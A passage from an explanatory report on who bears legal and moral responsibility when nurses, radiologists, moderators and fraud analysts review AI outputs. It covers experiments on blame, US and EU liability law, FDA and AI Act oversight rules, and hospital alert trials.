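Reading twice takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026). A hospital that wanted to give its radiologists this protection from malpractice liability would also have to give them more time. It is also unknown whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality too, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

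Virtual Radiologic, a company that reads scans for hospitals, has a cheaper arrangement, in which only disputed scans need another reading. Its chief medical officer, Ben Strong, told Carey that the company runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the AI disagrees with the report, a second radiologist reviews the case and returns it to the first, who decides whether to change the report.

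### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

Fault is less obvious when a physician rejects an AI's treatment recommendation than when a radiologist overrules a correct flag and misses something. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied this with an invented case about chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient. American adults then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

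In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. Higher ratings mean people found the decision more reasonable.

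| | Accepts standard dose | Rejects standard dose | Accepts unusual dose | Rejects unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All the groups thought accepting standard advice was more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, whether the physician accepted it made no significant difference in any of the three newer samples. In 2020, Americans slightly preferred physicians who accepted the unusual advice.

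A physician who rejects standard advice does two things that people dislike: departing from usual care and disagreeing with the AI. The American ratings from 2023 allow the two to be separated, because they fit a simple sum:

$$R=4.74+0.42A+0.29S$$

Here $R$ is the average rating, $A$ is 1 if the physician followed the AI's recommendation and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is 1 if the patient got the standard dose and 0 otherwise. Following the AI added 0.42 points to the rating, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. When the AI recommends an unusual dose, the physician can do only one of these. The two effects are nearly equal, so accepting and rejecting the recommendation get similar ratings.

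For 2020, the same calculation gives 1.22 points for following the AI and 0.68 for standard care. By 2023 the incentive to follow AI was only about a third as large, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as AI use became more common. The two experiments recruited people differently, so public opinion may not have changed that much, but the newer results don't support the prediction.

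Even the lowest rating in the newer experiment was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants thought a reasonable physician could have made any of these decisions. Tobia and colleagues also point out that real jurors would hear from expert witnesses on both sides, who might argue about whether physicians should trust the AI at all.

### The pressure to comply

People tended to judge the physicians in these cases who accepted the AI's advice more kindly than those who rejected it, even though the accepted advice turned out badly. A physician who is unsure about standard advice therefore has a legal reason to accept it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that overruling it would require a firm belief that another treatment is significantly better.

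The results of the brain bleed experiment give a rough idea of how strong this pressure is. Suppose a radiologist doubts a flag but could order another scan to be safe. Let $p$ be the chance that the flag is right, $L$ the expected cost to the radiologist of wrongly dismissing it, and $c$ the trouble of ordering the scan. A radiologist who considered only these costs would dismiss the flag if

$$p<\frac{c}{L}$$

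If disagreeing with a correct AI raises the chance of losing a lawsuit from 56.3% to 72.9%, $L$ rises by about 30%. A radiologist who would have accepted a 2% risk of missing a bleed would now accept only about 1.5%. The change is modest, and the calculation assumes that every claim goes to trial, which most don't. But lawsuits are a realistic worry, since Strong estimated that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim every seven years.

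Some of this extra caution will help patients, because some of the doubtful flags are correct. But the radiologist avoids risk by burdening others. Baird told Penn State that patients have to go through the additional tests and everyone pays through more expensive health care. Similarly, Melissa Beebe's patient had a blood test that Beebe thought unnecessary.

Deferral could reduce this pressure, because a professional can't contradict a system that gives no answer. But a jury might then hear that the system had flagged the case as difficult, which could make a hurried decision look worse. Neither of Bernstein's experiments included a system that deferred.

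### How colleagues and managers judge the decision

The German physicians' ratings are the closest evidence of what colleagues think. The physicians were more lenient than the American public, by about 0.7 points on average, but they too thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice. On average, following the AI's recommendation added 0.5 points to their ratings, while giving the standard dose added 0.2. For German laypeople, the figures were 0.2 and 0.3. A physician who overrules an AI therefore can't count on colleagues to judge the decision mainly by whether the treatment was standard.

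These physicians worked at four academic hospitals and were playing court experts, not deciding whether to discipline someone on their own ward. Their sample was also too small to rule out a sizeable preference for accepting unusual advice.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to fraud analysts because its experiment was set in banking. The experiment described a two-member team that processed loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was always a person, and the other was either an AI or a second person. It was unclear which member had caused the mistake.

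Participants in all four experiments held the person more responsible when the teammate was an AI rather than a human. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. In the largest, participants gave a loan employee about 66 points for a serious mistake made with an AI and 51 for the same mistake with a colleague. The effect appeared whether participants judged somebody else or imagined themselves in the job. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to a belief that AI has less freedom than a person to choose its actions.

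This supports Elish's idea that blame can fall on the nearest human, although the participants were members of the public, not bank managers. The researchers did not preregister their plans, but they found the same effect four times, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. When someone followed advice, participants shifted slightly less responsibility onto an AI adviser than onto a human one.

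There is much less evidence on what managers do after a real mistake. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* reports interviews with clinicians, administrators and developers. They mostly agreed that clinicians should bear the final responsibility, but many disagreed about how much should also fall on the developer or the health care organisation.

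### When workers feel less responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when software limits what they can do. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that flew by itself until it got into trouble, then handed control to them. This is close to a deferral, except that a second AI helped with the decision. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, the second AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available.

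In the tenth and last video, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people who had only one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with one option and people with six rated the AI's responsibility differently.

The people who felt less responsible therefore did not hold the developer more responsible. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the organisation that used the drone, whose role is comparable to that of a hospital or bank. The participants were also not professionals and had nothing at stake, unlike a nurse with a patient to think about.

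Participants made more accurate decisions when the AI gave them only one option, because it always included the correct action in the first nine videos. Two or four options did not improve accuracy over six. An employer could therefore give staff a second option that kept them feeling responsible without making their decisions more accurate. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

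Employers may also change how responsible people feel just by what they call the software. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues at the consulting firm BCG. They gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. Some managers read that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that a human team member named Alex had, and the rest that an AI team member named Alex-3 had.

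Across all 813 managers in the final sample, the labels made no significant difference. They had an effect only on managers whose organisation charts already listed AI agents. In that group, managers who thought the documents came from Alex-3 checked them less carefully than those who thought an AI tool had produced them. They also held themselves less accountable and the AI more accountable. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports these shifts in accountability as 9 and 8 percentage points respectively, but presents them as a general effect on managers.

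In the researchers' wider survey, 23% of managers worked at organisations with AI agents on their org charts. If the share was similar in the experiment, the evidence for the effect comes from about 190 people divided among three groups, which is enough to take the effect seriously but too few to be sure of its size.

BCG's result can be consistent with the banking experiments because the two made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared working with an AI to working with a person, while the BCG experiment compared an AI "employee" to an AI tool. People could blame themselves more when working with an AI than with a person, and still blame themselves less when their employer calls the AI a colleague rather than a tool.

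Workers who feel less responsible can still face the consequences. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp, who helped lead the BCG research, says a human has to be responsible because an AI can't be fired or given a performance review. If a bank called its AI agent a team member, its analysts might check the agent's work less carefully but still have to answer for what they approved.

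Many clinicians don't expect to be able to shift any responsibility. Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said they remained responsible even though they did not control how the AI worked. The intensive care nurses Sengul and colleagues interviewed felt much the same.

### Does blaming the professional let the vendor off?

Bernstein's jurors judged only the radiologist, so we don't know whether they thought the vendor was blameless or also liable. A juror can blame both parties more after reading about an AI, because blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total.

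Some experiments suggest that people divide blame, at least among humans. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the person using an AI lower ratings when the story also included its developer. Their ratings of the AI itself hardly changed. A nurse might therefore benefit if jurors also heard about the vendor's choices.

When surveys name several parties, respondents' answers depend on the question. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, over 80% of respondents said that the mental health professional would be responsible for an error made with AI. But when asked who should make sure the program was safe, 45.8% chose the company that made it, 27% the professional and 14.6% the health system. People seem able to expect a vendor to build a safe product and still blame the professional when something goes wrong.

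Blame also depends on the kind of failure. In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, 63.4% of responses blamed the manufacturer when a robot malfunctioned while carrying out a surgeon's plan. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, 39.5% blamed the surgeon, 25.1% the manufacturer and 21.3% the hospital. A missed sepsis alert is rarely as clear as a mechanical fault, so people may blame the makers of hospital software less often than they blamed the manufacturer in the first case.

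*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible, while physicians more often named developers and institutions. It also cites evidence that people blame institutions more after an error involving AI, unless the clinician has visibly engaged with the AI's output. If so, a hospital has its own reason to make nurses document that they checked an alert, because the record could protect the hospital as well as the nurse.

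Nurses are largely missing from this research. They have less authority than radiologists, and jurors might blame a nurse less if she had to wait for a physician, or more if she never called one. Tănase and colleagues note that the usual legal analysis of AI advice was developed for American physicians and applies to nurses only by analogy.

An experiment could fill much of this gap by asking jurors to rate separately how much they blame the nurse, the physician, the hospital and the vendor for a missed sepsis alert. Some jurors would read that the nurse was free to act, and others that the nurse needed permission. The researchers could also vary who chose the alert threshold and how many false alarms the nurse had already answered that shift.

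## How the law divides liability among worker, employer and vendor

Suppose a nurse on a busy American ward dismisses a sepsis alert as another false alarm, and the patient dies of sepsis. If the family sues, the hospital will probably pay any damages, but the state's nursing board can take away the nurse's licence. A prosecutor could also, in rare cases, bring charges. The vendor that built the model may not be involved in any of these proceedings.

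### Negligence and vicarious liability

To win a malpractice case, the family must prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that American and German law share this framework. Courts once judged a physician's conduct mainly by the profession's customs. They now tend to ask what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. If a court applies the same standard to the nurse, the nurse can point out how many alerts came in during that shift.

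Vicarious liability applies even if the hospital did nothing wrong, but it covers only the actions of employees. Most hospital nurses are employees, while many American physicians work in hospitals as independent contractors and carry their own insurance. If the nurse had passed the alert to one of these physicians, who then ignored it, the hospital could argue that the physician's insurer should pay.

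A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a hospital has its own duty to patients, and many other states have since adopted some version of the rule. The family could argue that the hospital breached this duty by choosing a threshold that produced too many false alarms, or by assigning too few nurses to answer the alarms.

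A malpractice settlement can go on a nurse's record even when the hospital pays it. Insurers and hospitals must report malpractice payments made on behalf of individual practitioners to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that licensing boards and hospitals can search. If the patient's family drops the nurse from the lawsuit and settles with the hospital alone, generally no one files a report about the nurse.

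### Licences and criminal charges

A nursing board decides whether a nurse is fit to practise. It can reprimand the nurse, require supervision or training, or suspend or revoke the licence, without waiting for a patient's family to win a lawsuit. The hospital's vicarious liability doesn't protect the nurse from these sanctions, because they apply to the nurse personally.

The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, shows how different the consequences can be for a worker and an employer. In December 2017 Vaught searched a computerised medicine cabinet for Versed, a sedative. When it didn't come up, Vaught used the cabinet's override function and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died. Vanderbilt settled with the family out of court, and prosecutors did not charge the hospital. Tennessee's nursing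 board revoked Vaught's licence in 2021. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the sentence was three years' probation.

The cabinet was not an AI system, and Vaught had missed several warnings, including the one on the vial. Vaught's lawyer argued that nurses at the hospital routinely used overrides because of technical problems with the cabinets. Prosecutions like this are rare, but the case shows why hearing that "the hospital is insured" may not comfort a nurse.

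Some countries write the nurse's responsibility into law. In Romania, according to Tănase and colleagues, each nurse has a personal duty of care that the nurse can't delegate and that an algorithm's recommendation doesn't remove.

### Contract terms that protect the vendor

The family could also sue the vendor, but American law makes this difficult. Manufacturers are liable for defective products, but courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. The vendor can also point out that the model flagged the patient and argue that the nurse's decision caused the death.

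Vendors have sometimes put a similar argument in their contracts. In a 2009 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described how vendors of hospital records software used "hold harmless" clauses to make customers responsible for errors, even ones the vendor knew about. The vendors reasoned that clinicians are trained professionals who should notice when the software is wrong. The article predates today's AI tools, and these contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to know how common such clauses are now.

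A contract can limit what the hospital recovers from the vendor, or make the hospital pay the vendor's share as well. In a hypothetical case, a jury awards the family $1 million and finds the nurse 50% at fault, the hospital 20% and the vendor 30%. The table shows who ends up paying.

| Contract between hospital and vendor | Nurse | Hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $0 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
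| Vendor owes the hospital at most $100,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Hospital covers all claims against the vendor | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The second row covers a case where the family collects the whole award from the hospital, as some states allow, and the hospital then tries to recover the vendor's share. The cap doesn't bind the family, who never signed the contract, so they could still collect the $300,000 by suing the vendor directly.

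The nurse pays nothing in any of these cases, even though the jury considers the nurse half at fault. When the hospital covers all claims, the vendor has little financial reason to prevent mistakes, as in the over-deferral example.

Companies can impose similar terms on their own customers. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

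### How a human reviewer can keep software unregulated

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and test results
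- it gives recommendations to a health care professional
- the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software

The last two criteria give the vendor a legal reason to include a human reviewer. Software that recommends treatments to a clinician can be exempt, while software that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device. Registered nurses and licensed practical nurses count as health care professionals, so a nurse can be the reviewer who makes the exemption possible.

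The FDA recommends that vendors satisfy the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, what data they used, and how well it performed. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. This could help a nurse who, like Melissa Beebe, can't tell why an algorithm flagged a patient. But the criterion concerns what the vendor intends and discloses. In its examples, the FDA assumes that the user will have "sufficient time and training", and a hospital can make that assumption false by cutting staff, even if the software stays the same.

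The exemption isn't available for urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that people rely on software too much when they have no time to consider other information. Its guidance treats software as a device if it analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional, or if it uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect deterioration. A tool like Duke's Sepsis Watch would therefore have trouble qualifying for the exemption.

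Small differences in purpose can determine whether the FDA enforces its device rules against software. The agency says it doesn't intend to enforce them against software that predicts a patient's general risk of future heart trouble from information such as weight and blood pressure, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and corrected it on January 29. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but left the agency's overall approach unchanged. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance isn't binding, so a vendor that disagrees with it could argue that the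 2016 law exempts its product.

Regulating an AI tool as a medical device doesn't necessarily help an injured patient sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most demanding process blocks many claims under state law. Most AI devices reach the market through an easier process, which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is similar to an existing one and generally doesn't block such claims.

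### California's AB 316

In California, a vendor or hospital sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it developed, modified or used cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, which became law on October 13, 2025 (CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025)), bars that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system (State of California's *California AB 316* (2025)).

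The law addresses a problem with negligence claims, which usually depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the law, warned that AI systems can behave in ways their developers and users could not foresee, so courts may struggle to decide who was at fault.

AB 316 doesn't make companies automatically liable for what their AI does. The law firm Baker Botts points out that a plaintiff must still prove that the system caused the harm and that the harm was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct. Defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm on its own, but they can present evidence that somebody else was at fault, so a vendor can still blame the nurse.

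The law has limited effect in cases of deferral, where a person always made the final decision. It could even work against the nurse, who also "used" the AI. The nurse could still argue that relying on the AI was reasonable, but not that the AI acted on its own.

Other states have put more responsibility on the professional. Since September 2025, Texas has required health care practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates.

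### European oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act covers what the human reviewer needs in more detail. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems and divides the duties between the "provider", usually the vendor, and the deployer.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and decide to disregard it. The design must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (European Commission's *Article 14*). Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission's *Article 26*). Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

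A nurse who needs a physician's approval to depart from a protocol could argue that the hospital has not provided the authority Article 26 requires. An argument about workload would be harder to win. Gaube and colleagues include available time among the organisational conditions for effective oversight, but Article 26 sets no limit on the number of cases and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether "necessary support" includes enough colleagues on the shift.

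The duty on automation bias may also be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 article, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. For example, a vendor could warn about over-reliance in its training materials, but a hospital could then give nurses so many alerts that they had no time to think about the warning.

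Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two). The Act doesn't fine the nurse or analyst who fails to notice an error. An injured patient can't claim compensation under the Act and would have to use national law or product liability law.

### The delay until 2027 and 2028

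None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and managing workers. For AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, including many medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The regulation's stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

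Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital that installed a sepsis model in July 2028 could therefore use it for years without meeting the duties in Article 26. The exemption could also discourage vendors from redesigning an old model, even if a new design would produce fewer false alarms.

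The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Fraud detection and moderation are not on the high-risk list

The AI Act treats nurses, moderators and fraud analysts differently. A sepsis or deterioration model may be high-risk because it is a medical device. The Romanian hospital's system is a certified device that required an outside assessment, so Tănase and colleagues expect it to be covered. Systems that prioritise patients in emergency care are also high-risk.

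Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, and it doesn't mention content moderation. People who review cases for fraud detection or content moderation systems therefore have no right under Article 26 to training, authority or support, even after 2027.

The exception for fraud has limits. According to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, under draft European Commission guidelines a high-risk system stays high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud, unless the fraud function is a separate system with its own purpose. A bank couldn't avoid the rules by adding a fraud check to its credit-scoring model. The exception also applies only to credit, not public benefits. Annex III separately lists systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so it would probably cover a European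 version of MiDAS.

A deferral policy could also be high-risk because of how it treats staff. Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. A simple fraud threshold does neither, but a system that sends each alert to the analyst with the best record on similar cases might well qualify, as might one that tracks when analysts are making more mistakes. The high-risk rules would then cover the software that assigns the alerts but not the fraud model that generates them.

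### Software as a product

Europe's new Product Liability Directive could make vendors pay more often. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. National governments must write it into their own laws by the same date.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link when the evidence makes it likely. ActuIA explains that a company that sells another firm's AI agent under its own brand can also be liable.

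The directive also limits the two defences that help American vendors most. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, or reduce what it owes them because a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective model and a careless nurse both caused a patient's death, the family could recover the full amount from the vendor, although national law might let the vendor try to recover part of it from the hospital.

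Proving that an alert system is defective may still be difficult. The legal test is whether the product provides the safety people are entitled to expect. If a vendor discloses that its model misses 40% of sepsis cases, a missed case alone won't prove a defect. The vendor might also blame the threshold the hospital chose.

The directive covers death, injury, certain psychological harm and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. It therefore won't help a customer whose bank blocks an honest payment or releases a fraudulent one, nor someone who loses income because a platform deletes their account.

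A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap by making it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, including some for financial loss or discrimination. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament. One difficulty is how to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system.

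Members of the Parliament argued over the withdrawn directive in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for companies to prevent harm, and a patient or customer who has already been harmed needs a way to get compensation.

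### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

Content moderators rarely face legal liability for a wrong decision. They need no professional licence, and lawsuits over posts normally target the author or the platform. Their employer can still dismiss them, as happened at Cognizant. Governments that want to hold an individual responsible for a platform's failures tend to target senior staff. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, allows prosecutors to charge senior managers over certain failures to give the regulator information.

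The platform often pays nothing either. In the United States, Section 230 protects its decisions to remove posts and generally protects it from claims over what users post. In the EU, a platform isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about if it acts quickly once it finds out.

Under this European rule, software may flag a post without giving the company knowledge that it is illegal, but a moderator who opens an obviously illegal post probably gives it that knowledge. A platform that sends more posts to people may therefore acquire more duties to act, and a long queue could create legal as well as practical problems.

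The EU's Digital Services Act also requires all but the smallest platforms to decide users' complaints about moderation decisions under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Meta's plan did not include this safeguard for appeals about single posts, but its complaints process in the EU must involve people.

The law sets no minimum amount of human supervision. A platform could assign a moderator to each complaint, or let software draft the decisions and have one employee supervise thousands of them. Very large platforms must report how many people moderate content in each EU language and what training and support they receive, which gives regulators some basis for judging whether the supervision is real. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The platform pays them, not the moderator, though its contract with the AI vendor may require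 the vendor to cover them.

### Criminal liability in banks

An analyst looking for money laundering can face a greater legal risk than a moderator. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people who work in banks and other regulated businesses can commit a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, by failing to report a suspicion of money laundering. Analysts can be guilty even if they suspected nothing, provided they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. An employee normally meets the duty by reporting to the bank's nominated officer, who must then decide whether to tell the authorities and can also be prosecuted.

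The duty to report depends on information reaching a person. If software closes an alert that nobody sees, no analyst has failed to report it, although the bank may have broken its own duties to monitor customers. If the software passes the alert to an analyst, the analyst may have reasonable grounds for suspicion, so deferral can create a personal criminal risk for the analyst. An analyst who approved an AI agent's closures, spending 28 seconds on each, would take on this risk many times a day.

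Analysts who had no actual suspicion have a defence if their employer failed to give them the required training, and a court must also consider whether they followed official guidance. Prosecutions for this offence alone are uncommon, but the possibility gives analysts a strong reason to report doubtful cases. In both Britain and the United States, the law generally protects employees who report a suspicion in good faith. A needless report is therefore much safer for them than a missed one, though the customer may have to wait for the money.

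American regulators have mostly pursued banks and senior officers. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000. The bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could generate and employed too few people to investigate them, and LaFontaine had received warnings about both problems. Thomas Haider, MoneyGram's former chief compliance officer, settled a similar case in 2017 for $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies.

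In 2018, U.S. Bank's settlements over its own failures totaled $613 million, more than a thousand times LaFontaine's fine. The case is also a warning to banks that want software to pass on fewer alerts when analysts are busy. That approach may be sensible for routine payments, but in money-laundering work it could look like an automated version of the cap.

### Who pays for fraud

British law puts much of the cost of payment scams on the companies that handle the money. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

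If an analyst releases a £10,000 transfer that turns out to be a scam, the sending and receiving firms normally owe £5,000 each. They would owe the same if the model had released it, just as a merchant that bears its own fraud losses does so whether a person or a model approved the payment. The analyst doesn't have to contribute, though the bank may discipline them for the mistake.

The rule gives firms less reason to worry about delaying honest payments. British law lets a bank that reasonably suspects fraud hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days. This gives analysts time to call the customer, but a slow queue can also hold up an honest purchase. The bank must cover interest and charges that the customer incurs because of the delay, which will usually be much less than the cost of reimbursing a scam victim.

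Customers may also have rights over the decision. EU data protection law generally restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a bank might not avoid the rule just by having an analyst approve whatever its software recommends.

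Vendors of fraud software are harder to hold liable. The bank's customer usually has no contract with them, and the new product liability rules exclude purely financial losses. The bank can sue under its own contract if the software doesn't work as promised, though the contract may cap damages. People accused by the MiDAS system did sue its contractors, but that case ended in a small settlement.

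### Hospitals, platforms and banks compared

| | Who usually pays | Who can face discipline or prosecution | What can reach the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | The hospital or its insurer; a contractor physician's insurer | Nurses and physicians, through employers and licensing boards; prosecution is rare | Negligence and product claims; the hospital's contract; device regulation; in the EU, the new product liability rules and, from 2028, the AI Act |
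| Platforms | Often nobody; the platform if it breaks the Digital Services Act | Moderators, through their employers; in Britain, senior managers for certain offences | Mainly the platform's contract; a platform that builds its own AI is also the vendor |
| Banks and payment firms | The firm, for regulatory fines and, in Britain, most scam losses; often the customer for other losses | Analysts, through their employers; British analysts and nominated officers for failing to report; American compliance officers through fines and bans | Mainly the bank's contract; EU product liability rules exclude purely financial losses, and fraud detection is not on the AI Act's high-risk list |

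## Do patients, users and customers fare better?

Hospitals have the best evidence on whether escalation prevents harm, because some have randomly assigned wards to work with or without an alert. Platforms and banks mostly publish totals, which mix the effect of human review with the effects of everything else they do. Nearly all the hospital studies test alerts rather than deferral. COMPOSER is only a partial exception, because it abstains on unfamiliar patients.

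### Fewer deaths and more transfers in the CONCERN trial

The strongest result comes from CONCERN, a Columbia University model. Nurses often notice small changes in a patient, such as paler skin or slight confusion, and respond by checking more often and writing more. The model uses that pattern to estimate the patient's risk. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals either to see the model's scores for a year or to work as usual. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

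Everyone on the patient's team, from nurses to physicians, could see the score as a green, yellow or red icon on their patient list. The icon didn't interrupt them or require a response, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for patients who were getting worse.

| | Units with scores | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.53%) | 377 (1.35%) |
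| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated that the scores lowered the risk of death by 35.6% and raised the risk of an unexpected transfer to intensive care by 24.9%. NEJM Journal Watch estimates that the scores prevented one death for every 250 patients. Rossetti and colleagues think the extra transfers helped because patients reached intensive care early enough to be treated. That is plausible, but each transfer also adds work for the ward and the intensive care unit, and the trial did not measure staff workload.

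More transfers could also have reduced the recorded deaths without saving anyone, because the researchers counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the stay. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains less than half of the result. At the usual-care rates, the units with scores would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than that. Even if all 58 extra patients had died in intensive care, there would still have been about 75 fewer deaths than expected.

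### Alerts that nurses must answer

SCREEN, a randomised trial of 60,055 patients in Saudi Arabia, tested a more demanding alert. It flagged possible sepsis from three simple signs (breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state), without AI. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a physician both had to acknowledge it.

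About 3.2% of patients died on wards with the alert and 3.1% on wards without it, but after adjustment the researchers estimated that the alert lowered the risk of death by 15%. Critical Care Reviews warns that this estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. All the wards began with a silent alert and switched to a visible one in random order, so patients with the visible alert tended to arrive later, during the pandemic. Of these patients, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Adjusting for this was reasonable, but the benefit would be more certain if the raw death rate had also been lower with the alert.

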